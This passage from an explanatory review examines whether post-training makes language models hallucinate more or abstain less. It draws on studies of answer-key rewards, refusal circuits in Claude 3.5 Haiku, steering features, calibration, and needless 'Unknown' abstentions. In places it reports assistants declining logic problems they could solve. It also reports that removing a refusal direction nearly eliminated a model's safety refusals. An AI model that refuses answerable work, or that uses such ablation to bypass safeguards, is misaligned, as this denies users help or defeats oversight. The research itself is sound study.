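Developers use rewards of this kind to train many reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If such rewards suppress abstention, these models should be worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. Others had a false premise or no known answer. Asking for clarification or correcting the premise counted as abstaining. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

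| Model | Abstained when it should | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B, built from it | 43% | 80% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention fell by an average of 24% across these two pairs. The figure is in percentage points, so the reasoning versions abstained about a third less often than the models they came from.

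But the two reasoning models in the table learned by imitation. Their developers fine-tuned them on written examples of reasoning, which for the first model came from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They may have picked up a habit of guessing that rewards had created in the model they imitated. Equally, the examples may have contained very few abstentions, which would make this a case of the fine-tuning problem that Schulman described.

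The same benchmark includes a more direct test using the Tülu 3 models. The Allen Institute for AI released these models at successive stages of post-training, so the researchers could measure each stage separately.

| Tülu 3 model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After right-or-wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| 70 billion parameters | 57% | 67% | 66% |

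Kirichenko and colleagues say that the last training stage "degrades abstention", but it lowered the abstention rate by only one or two points. The language model they used to detect abstentions agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so a change this small is weak evidence. The results are a bigger problem for the people-pleasing explanation, because preference training raised abstention by ten points at both model sizes. OpenAI's o1, which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained in 66% of the cases where it should have, close to GPT-4o's 69%, although the two models differ in many other ways.

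Longer reasoning can reduce abstention without any further training. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it became more accurate on mathematics and science questions but generally abstained no more often, and on some sets less often. The models frequently expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but don't act on it by abstaining. Training that rewarded the final answer and gave no credit for acting on doubt would produce this behavior, but so would training on confident examples.

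The best-known figures on reasoning models come from OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. It compares the two models with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column is 100% minus the other two figures, which assumes that OpenAI calculated the hallucination rate as a share of all questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
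| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. More surprisingly, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 while also getting more answers right. OpenAI says o3 "tends to make more claims overall". On the assumption above, it answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If each right answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, o3 scores higher, but deducting more than about 0.7 points per error would put o1 ahead.

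The pattern fits the scoring explanation, but the system card doesn't identify the cause and calls for more research. We can't tell whether the rewards were responsible without knowing how OpenAI's training changed between o1 and o3.

More recent models show that the problem isn't inherent to reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini also reasons before answering, but it abstains on SimpleQA far more often than o4-mini, and GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is well below that of GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from the published scores which changes in training caused this, but the scores make it hard to argue that the incentive to guess can't be overcome.

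### How this differs from pleasing people

The scoring and people-pleasing explanations both predict that models will guess, but they differ on whether models will hedge those guesses. Suppose the right answer is 12 and a model replies, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's 12." The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score such replies lower because of the hedge, while grading against an answer key gives them full credit. A model trained only with answer keys would lose no points by hedging every guess.

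Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it states the answer as a fact, and under Yona and colleagues' definition only a confident error is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is a deliberate simplification that leaves out phrases such as "I would guess". The confident tone must have another source. It could come from pretraining, since most writers state facts without hedging, from example answers, or from a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores.

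The two kinds of reward might therefore harm the same assistant in different ways, if scoring against an answer key discourages "I don't know" and the reward model discourages "I'm not sure". Correcting only the reward model would then leave the assistant guessing, but it would tell users when it was unsure. If developers instead only gave credit for abstaining, the assistant would guess less often but state its remaining guesses as confidently as before.

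## The case that post-training creates the ability to say "I don't know"

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". The model didn't recognise the name, but a sentence that begins this way usually ends with a sport. The researchers then asked as a user would: "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." The model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

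*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) treats making up an answer as natural behaviour for a language model and saying "I don't know" as a result of fine-tuning. This nearly reverses the people-pleasing explanation. If this is right, assistants learn to decline during post-training, and they hallucinate where that training did not work.

Both replies came from the finished assistant, though. The researchers got the first one by leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The comparison shows that declining depends on the chat format, but it doesn't show which stage of training created that dependence.

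### A circuit for declining

A neuron in a language model often has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of Haiku out of 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyming word. The researchers traced, one prompt at a time, how features strengthened or weakened each other to produce a particular word. Because the substitute only approximates Haiku, they checked their conclusions by turning features up or down in Haiku itself.

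In the Batkin question, features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely, but a stronger pathway led to "I apologize" through a group of "can't answer" features. These features are also active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information, and they received direct input from features that are active in almost any chat. Lindsey and colleagues infer that declining is Haiku's default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names added to the tendency to decline, and they too seemed to be on by default for any name.

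Haiku can answer a question only if something suppresses its default "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the default ones, and the model replied "Basketball".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, Haiku responded that it couldn't name one with confidence. But it answered the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the same "known answer" features as Michael Jordan's. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this was enough to suppress the default, and that the model then produced a plausible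 guess.

They tested the account by changing the features:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features turned down | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features turned up | Doesn't decline |
| Batson's paper | "Known answer" features turned up | Makes up an answer |
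| Karpathy's paper | "Known answer" features turned down a lot | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the proposed mechanism. The exception is the attempt to make Haiku decline the Jordan question by turning up the "unknown name" features. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

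The evidence for the circuit comes from one model and a few names. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. Their examples show that a hallucination can arise this way, but we can't tell from them how many hallucinations do.

The circuit doesn't explain some hallucinations well. An abbreviation that the model doesn't recognise should leave the default "I don't know" in place, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up a meaning for PGGB. The newer model may work differently, or the letters may have resembled a fund's name closely enough to count as familiar. Researchers would have to trace the model's computation for that reply to find out.

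Helpfulness training could also do harm through this circuit. An assistant that declined every question would be useless, so training has to set how much familiarity is enough to switch off the default refusal. If the people comparing answers dislike needless refusals, the model could end up needing very little. The weak activation in the Karpathy case is consistent with this, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't vary Haiku's training, so they can't say what set that threshold.

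### Recognition before assistant training

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two stages of training by finding features in a base model and then testing them in the assistant built from it. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about almost 35,000 named players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

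To look inside the models they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. They scored each feature by how well it picked out unknown names:

separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A feature active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Some features scored well on all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

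Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features. Steering replaces the model's activations x with

x + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They used 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of name, and removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the unsteered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and steering made it invent an answer.

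The steering was crude, since the added direction was about twice the size of the activations it modified. Asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering and declined to answer with moderate steering. At a strength of 500, within the range used in the main test, it called him a professional soccer player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

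Even so, the features came from a base model and affected the assistant's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning used an existing mechanism. They also found that the "unknown" feature has an effect unrelated to refusal. It reduces how much later parts of the model attend to a name when retrieving facts about it. According to Google's report on Gemma 2, the developers included training examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. Such examples could have connected the existing signal to a reply such as "I don't have access to that information".

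Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found that models without assistant training contain information about what they can answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a 52-billion-parameter model, then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right.

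The table shows how well the predictions separated questions the model could usually answer from those it couldn't. Each score is the chance that a question of the first kind gets a higher prediction than one of the second, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
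| Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictions also changed sensibly with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. That rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

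A model could do fairly well on this test by learning which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. On average, each model's predicted chance of answering correctly was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. So the predictions partly reflect what the particular model knows, but the difference is small, and much of their accuracy may come from recognizing obscure questions.

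The claim that post-training creates the ability to say "I don't know" is therefore a little misleading. Pretraining seems to give the model a rough signal of what is familiar, and later training teaches it to use that signal. Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models further before the signal appeared in an output.

### Recognition without declining

If declining depends on that later training, some assistants should recognise that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found this in four Bielik models, which are Polish assistants with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked each model to say who 126 athletes were, in one sentence per athlete. A third were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented, with plausible Polish names like "Roman Lewandowicz".

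A simple classifier could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly using the models' activations before they produced a word. It scored at least 0.99 on the scale in the last table. Yet in 2,520 sampled answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models hedged once and declined twice, both times in answers from the largest model.

The experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it doesn't prove that examples of declining would have helped. But Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests that they would, because training on "I don't know" answers taught a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

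Another assistant, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B, seems to have learned to decline questions about recent years without learning to decline when it lacks a fact. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. The questions also included 153 obscure ones about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got about two thirds of these wrong and never declined.

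Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up in Qwen. The model seems to try to answer as usual even when the fact is missing. Its default is therefore close to the opposite of the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

Differences in training may be the reason. Kazei found that the activations of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B carry a much stronger signal than Qwen's of whether the model's answer will be right. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, predictions made from the activations beat predictions made from the question alone, by a margin 5.7 times as large for Llama as for Qwen. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's post-training in which Meta created refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly. According to Kazei, the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar, although the Gemma 2 report does mention examples that encourage refusals. The comparison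 is only weak evidence that such training sets the default, because Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways and a stronger signal doesn't by itself make a model decline to answer.

Larger comparisons also show that assistants differ in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise particular names, found that one group of models often replied "unknown" while another always produced a confident biography. A model can be more careful about some subjects than others. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that asks about things that don't exist, Claude was especially prone to accepting invented species of plants and bacteria as real.

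So an assistant may or may not decline by default. This is consistent with the view that post-training creates the habit, but it also means that we can't treat Haiku's circuit as representative of assistants in general.

### Familiar subjects and false answers

An assistant that reliably declined questions about unfamiliar names would still hallucinate about familiar ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal signals mostly indicate whether it is recalling something about a subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

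Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer has little to do with the subject. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it is a plausible birthplace. In an associated hallucination, a real connection leads to a false answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model might give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. People can easily make this kind of error too. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a true statement, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.

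To sort real errors into these categories, they gave 12,293 unfinished sentences about facts from Wikidata to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the model and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers.

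Llama completed 3,506 sentences correctly and made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated. The share was higher for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. For those subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of errors were associated. People presumably ask about popular subjects more often, which would make associated errors more common in everyday use than in the full test.

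The cut-off between the categories is somewhat arbitrary. Reliance on the subject is a matter of degree, and because the researchers set the threshold at the average for right answers, some right answers must fall below it. Still, the two groups behaved very differently. The next table shows how well several signals separated Llama's errors from its right answers, on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

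| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last word of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A developer who trusted the model's probabilities would catch most unassociated errors but do no better than chance on associated ones. The model's activations contain slightly more information about associated errors than its probabilities do, but not enough to rely on. Much of the success of Gao and colleagues' H-Neurons may also come from detecting unassociated errors, since their study didn't separate the two kinds.

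Cheang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach Llama to decline. They fine-tuned one version on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing the false answers with refusals, and on 1,000 right answers, which they left unchanged. For a second version, they used associated errors instead. They tested both versions on 200 new examples of each kind.

The first version declined 82% of the prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% (56 of 200) of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% (59 of 200) of the prompts that the original model had answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell associated errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors barely helped. The second version declined 33% of the prompts that had led to the new associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to the unassociated ones.

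Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated error, since the paper it named is closely related to his field. The Bielik models made similar mistakes. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model got all five right for only 19 athletes under strict grading, or 33 under more lenient grading. Strict grading also penalised answers that hit the length limit, but when the smaller models failed, they had usually identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

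If familiarity with a subject switches off the habit of declining, the habit offers the least protection against hallucination when a model has many true associations with the subject but no firm memory of the fact in question. Training on more examples of "I don't know" may not solve the problem, because in these cases the model has no clear internal difference between facts it remembers and facts it doesn't.

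But the limit may be less severe in practice. Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions on two fairly small models, and they didn't ask the models to state their confidence or check their answers. A model that reasons before it replies could list what it has learned about Obama's birth and detect a conflict. A model with a search engine doesn't need to rely on its memory.

### One decision or many

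Most of this evidence concerns replies of a few words. When Haiku names a sport or a paper, the choice between answering and apologising comes at the start. A biography contains dozens of claims, and a model that is right to begin one may still lack half the dates. To avoid making them up, it would have to repeatedly stop or hedge partway through. Lindsey and colleagues' examples don't show whether the "can't answer" features can make a model do that.

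Kazei's experiments suggest that even a short reply involves more than one decision. Pushing Qwen's activations in the direction associated with refusal made it begin most of its fabricated answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals under a very strong push, but only 30% to 40% under weaker ones.

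Some evidence suggests that the signal for unfamiliar names persists in longer text. Brzezinka describes a 2025 study in which Obeso and colleagues used it to detect invented names while a model was still writing a long answer. But the fact that an outside detector can read the signal doesn't mean the model acts on it, as the Bielik models show. Names are also only part of the problem, because a biography of a well-known person can contain only familiar names and still get the dates, prizes and connections between them wrong.

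## Whether hallucination rises or falls after post-training

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default and Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default, but both have already been post-trained, so comparing them doesn't show how post-training changed either one. A better test is to compare an assistant with its own base model, and ideally with the versions in between. The five explanations predict different results for this test.

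| Explanation | Wrong answers after post-training | Abstention after post-training | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About as common as before | No prediction | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | More common if the examples contain unfamiliar facts | Falls | Supervised fine-tuning |
| People-pleasing | More common and more confident | Falls | Preference training |
| Scoring | More common, along with right answers | Falls | Reinforcement learning against an answer key |
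| Learned abstention | Less common | Rises | Any stage that teaches declining |

If several explanations are right, their effects could cancel. An assistant might learn from example answers to decline questions, then unlearn this when it is graded against an answer key that rewards guessing. Comparing only the first and last versions would show almost no change. Models that developers release at each stage of training, such as Tülu 3, are useful because they make the changes in between visible. In the Tülu 3 models, abstention rose by ten points during preference training and then fell by one or two.

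### Calibration usually gets worse

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, which is the oldest evidence that post-training does harm. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) says later studies consistently found the same, but notes that OpenAI didn't analyse how the underlying probabilities had shifted.

How much fine-tuning harms calibration depends on the training data. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that Alpaca's examples did the most harm and the volunteer-written Open Assistant data did less, perhaps because many of Alpaca's examples resemble each other. Longer training made calibration worse in almost all the experiments. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the harm.

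In a multiple-choice test, the model's confidence is simply the probability it gives to a letter. Free text has no such number, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, dealt with this by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same answer:

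confidence = max over answers k of Σ p(z | question)

The sum is over every text z that expresses answer k. The researchers estimated it by having a model answer each question 50 times and grouping the replies by meaning. If the model answers Paris 35 times, its confidence in Paris is 70%. A semantically calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

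Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, harder factual questions from SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were not well calibrated and were typically overconfident, repeating an answer more often than its accuracy justified.

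The explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining keeps δ small. A base model that gave too much probability to its top answers could predict its training text better by lowering those probabilities slightly. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven.

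A model can easily learn an adjustment only if it can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. In a test on school mathematics, the Qwen2.5 base models that could more easily learn to make this prediction were also better calibrated. The argument doesn't cover preference training or reinforcement learning, because neither minimises the pretraining loss. Supervised fine-tuning does minimise it, so the theory allows a fine-tuned model to stay calibrated, at least on questions like those in its training data.

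Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training was the main cause of the miscalibration, but the comparison covers only one small model from 2023, and the earlier results with Alpaca show that supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration.

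Even where preference training causes the loss of calibration, the people comparing answers may not have preferred confident ones. Any training that maximises a reward favours concentrating probability on the highest-scoring answer, which makes a model give the same answer more often, whatever the reward is for. Training against an answer key would tend to do the same. The loss of calibration therefore does little to distinguish the people-pleasing explanation from the scoring one.

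Reasoning also affects calibration, even without post-training. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 replies than its accuracy warranted. Comparing a base model that answers at once with an assistant that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of post-training.

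### Overconfident but wrong less often

A model can lose calibration in this sense without producing more falsehoods, and it may even produce far fewer. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer to a certain kind of question 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over many alternatives. If it is calibrated, the most common answer is right on 60% of these questions. But a user who asks once gets that answer only 60% of the time, so the reply is right in about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of cases, plus a few in which an alternative is right.

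If post-training makes the model give its most common answer every time, its accuracy rises from about 36% to 60%, and its errors fall from about 64% to 40%. Its confidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues measure it, is now 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 40 points. The model hasn't learned any new facts, and a developer could have got the same improvement in accuracy from the base model by always taking its most common answer. The result of comparing the two models therefore depends on how researchers sample their replies.

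Abstention can also reduce errors while calibration gets worse. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions, with 90% accuracy on the easier half and 20% on the harder half. It gets 55 right and 45 wrong. A tuned model that abstains on the harder half, and gives the same answer every time it is asked one of the other questions, gets 45 right and 5 wrong. It makes 40 fewer false statements, but it is overconfident by ten points on the questions it answers, because it gives one answer 100% of the time and is right on only 90% of them.

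Post-training can also worsen calibration without making more answers false. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different false birthdays for Adam Kalai. If further training had made it say 3 July every time, its calibration would have been worse, but every reply would still have been false. The main loss would have been the variation between replies, which developers can use as a warning. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, comparing two replies still caught most of the errors made by three leading assistants, so post-training had not eliminated that variation.

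A well-calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. Among the base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. A small base model that knows few answers to SimpleQA can be calibrated by spreading its probability over many possible answers, but any single reply will probably be false. Calibration plots are therefore a poor substitute for counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

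### What post-training changes inside the model

Post-training might increase falsehoods by damaging the model's knowledge or by changing how the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and ran some tests on other models.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement, replacing the model's internal activity at one layer and word with the activity from the true statement. If this pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the copied activity carried relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the knowledge was stored. The maps for Llama's base and post-trained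 versions were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

Du and colleagues also computed a "truthfulness direction", the difference between a model's average activations on true and on false statements:

t = (average activation on true statements) − (average activation on false statements)

The direction that separates true from false statements inside the base model worked almost as well in the post-trained Llama as that model's own direction. It classified statements with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the subject, and was never more than 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the post-trained model's own. Adding or subtracting it could also change whether the post-trained model labeled a statement true or false, about as effectively as using that model's own direction.

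Safety refusal was different. The researchers computed a second direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, and tested it on 100 of each.

| Change to the finished Llama model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own refusal direction removed (harmful) or added (harmless) | 1% | 100% |
| The base model's refusal direction removed (harmful) or added (harmless) | 95% | 8% |

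The base model's direction had little effect on the finished model, so post-training seems to have built most of the mechanism for safety refusals. But the base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests, and its direction made the version with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of the harmless ones.

These results count against the idea that post-training makes models lose track of what is true. They fit better with a change in how models use their knowledge, as does the finding that base models already have features for unfamiliar names. But the models only had to judge simple statements, which is much easier than recalling a stranger's birthday. Accuracy could also change even if the map stays the same, so the study doesn't conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' evidence that learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones.

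Du and colleagues had less success in explaining the change in confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", which make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which answer is most likely. Base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so something else must cause the overconfidence.

### Abstaining on questions that have an answer

Three of the explanations predict that post-training will reduce abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in some models. They gave the models logic problems, each with a set of statements and a conclusion that was either true or false, then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option.

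The main test used three commercial assistants: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When "Unknown" was added as an option, they chose it on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had an answer, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The same option made little difference on four-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects, where no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time. A meaningless option such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". One model's output explained the choice of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

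Ling and colleagues conclude that the models often decline when they could have answered. To check, they took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed the option. The models then got about 66% right. Since a coin flip would get half of them right, the share s that a model could really solve satisfies

0.66 = s + (1 − s)/2

which gives s = 0.32. About a third of the abstentions were therefore needless, or roughly 11 in every 100 problems. On the other two thirds the models had no better than a coin flip to offer.

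Part of the fall in accuracy also comes from fewer lucky guesses rather than a loss of ability. On the harder of the two sets of problems, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" 69% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 23%. Without that option, it correctly answered only 52.5% of the problems it marked "Unknown", which is barely better than chance. Accuracy alone therefore makes the model look much worse for declining to guess.

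A more basic difficulty is that "Unknown" is ambiguous in a logic problem. It can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the statements don't settle the question, and the second is a claim about the problem that can be false. When asked to choose between these meanings, the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the problem being unanswerable. By Yona and colleagues' definition, some of these replies would be hallucinations rather than admissions of ignorance. But the models weren't choosing "Unknown" at random, since they chose it 85.1% of the time on separate problems that really were unanswerable.

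The 34.5% figure comes from finished assistants, so it can't show which stage of training produced the behavior. To find out, Ling and colleagues tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They measured how much the extra option raised the log probability of the word "Unknown" in each model's later layers.

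| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Average rise over the last eight layers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.63 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much more responsive to the option to decline, while reinforcement learning alone made it less responsive than the base model. This fits the view that models learn to decline from examples, as well as Shi and colleagues' finding that training on an answer key suppresses abstention. But these results measure changes in log probability, not abstention rates. The log probability of declining can rise steeply from almost nothing without making it the most likely reply, and a small rise could start from a high or low level.

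Actual rates come from the base and tuned versions of four Gemma 4 models. The two smaller tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than their base models. On the harder set, each point of accuracy they gained came with roughly one more point of needless abstention. The gap in how often base and tuned models chose "Unknown" nearly closed at the two larger sizes, partly because the larger base models chose it more often than the smaller ones did, and partly because the larger tuned models chose it less often.

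So instruction tuning doesn't always suppress abstention, and R-Tuning's earlier results for LLaMA-7B also suggested this. Ling and colleagues suggest that training examples ending in "Unknown" look alike whether the problem has no answer or is too hard, so a model may learn when declining looks appropriate instead of when it lacks the answer. That would explain how an assistant can decline a logic problem it could solve and still invent a meaning for PGGB, since nothing in the question about PGGB suggests that declining is an option.

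Ling and colleagues' stronger claim, that the model's reasoning preserves the right answer until a late step overrides it, has less support. When the models abstained, their written reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and to the wrong one in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this split is indistinguishable from an even one.

### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

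A base model continues a document, so a bare question may lead it to write more questions instead of an answer. Researchers usually solve this by putting examples in the prompt, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with five questions and answers. If every example contains a definite answer, the prompt implies that every question should get one. That prompt works for measuring calibration, but it can't show how often the base model would abstain.

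Adding "I don't know" to some of the examples would make the base model abstain more, and how much more would depend on which examples the researcher chose. Some researchers also tell the base model that it may decline, as in the R-Tuning experiments. A base model therefore has no single abstention rate to compare with that of its tuned version.

Using the same prompt for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant's habit of declining to answer can depend on the chat format, as Haiku's did. If researchers test the assistant in the base model's format, they may switch off the behaviour that post-training created. If they test each model in its usual format, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from training rather than the prompt.

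Grading can change the result just as much. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions without hedging and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Its tuned version gives the same answers but says "I'm not sure, but I think" before 30 of the wrong ones. A grader who ignores the hedges will count 60 errors for both models, while one who treats hedged answers as uncertain rather than wrong will count only 30 for the tuned model.

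Real evaluations differ in this way. Shi and colleagues define abstention narrowly, while Kirichenko and colleagues define it broadly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes graders who sorted answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain. The right way to treat hedged errors depends on the purpose. They matter less to a reader who will check them, but they are still errors when measuring how much the model knows.

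Finally, developers change many things at once in post-training, including how the model reasons and how long its answers are. Although the models are small, the Mistral and Olmo comparisons are informative because they separate at least some of the stages.

### Right answers, errors and abstentions in late 2026

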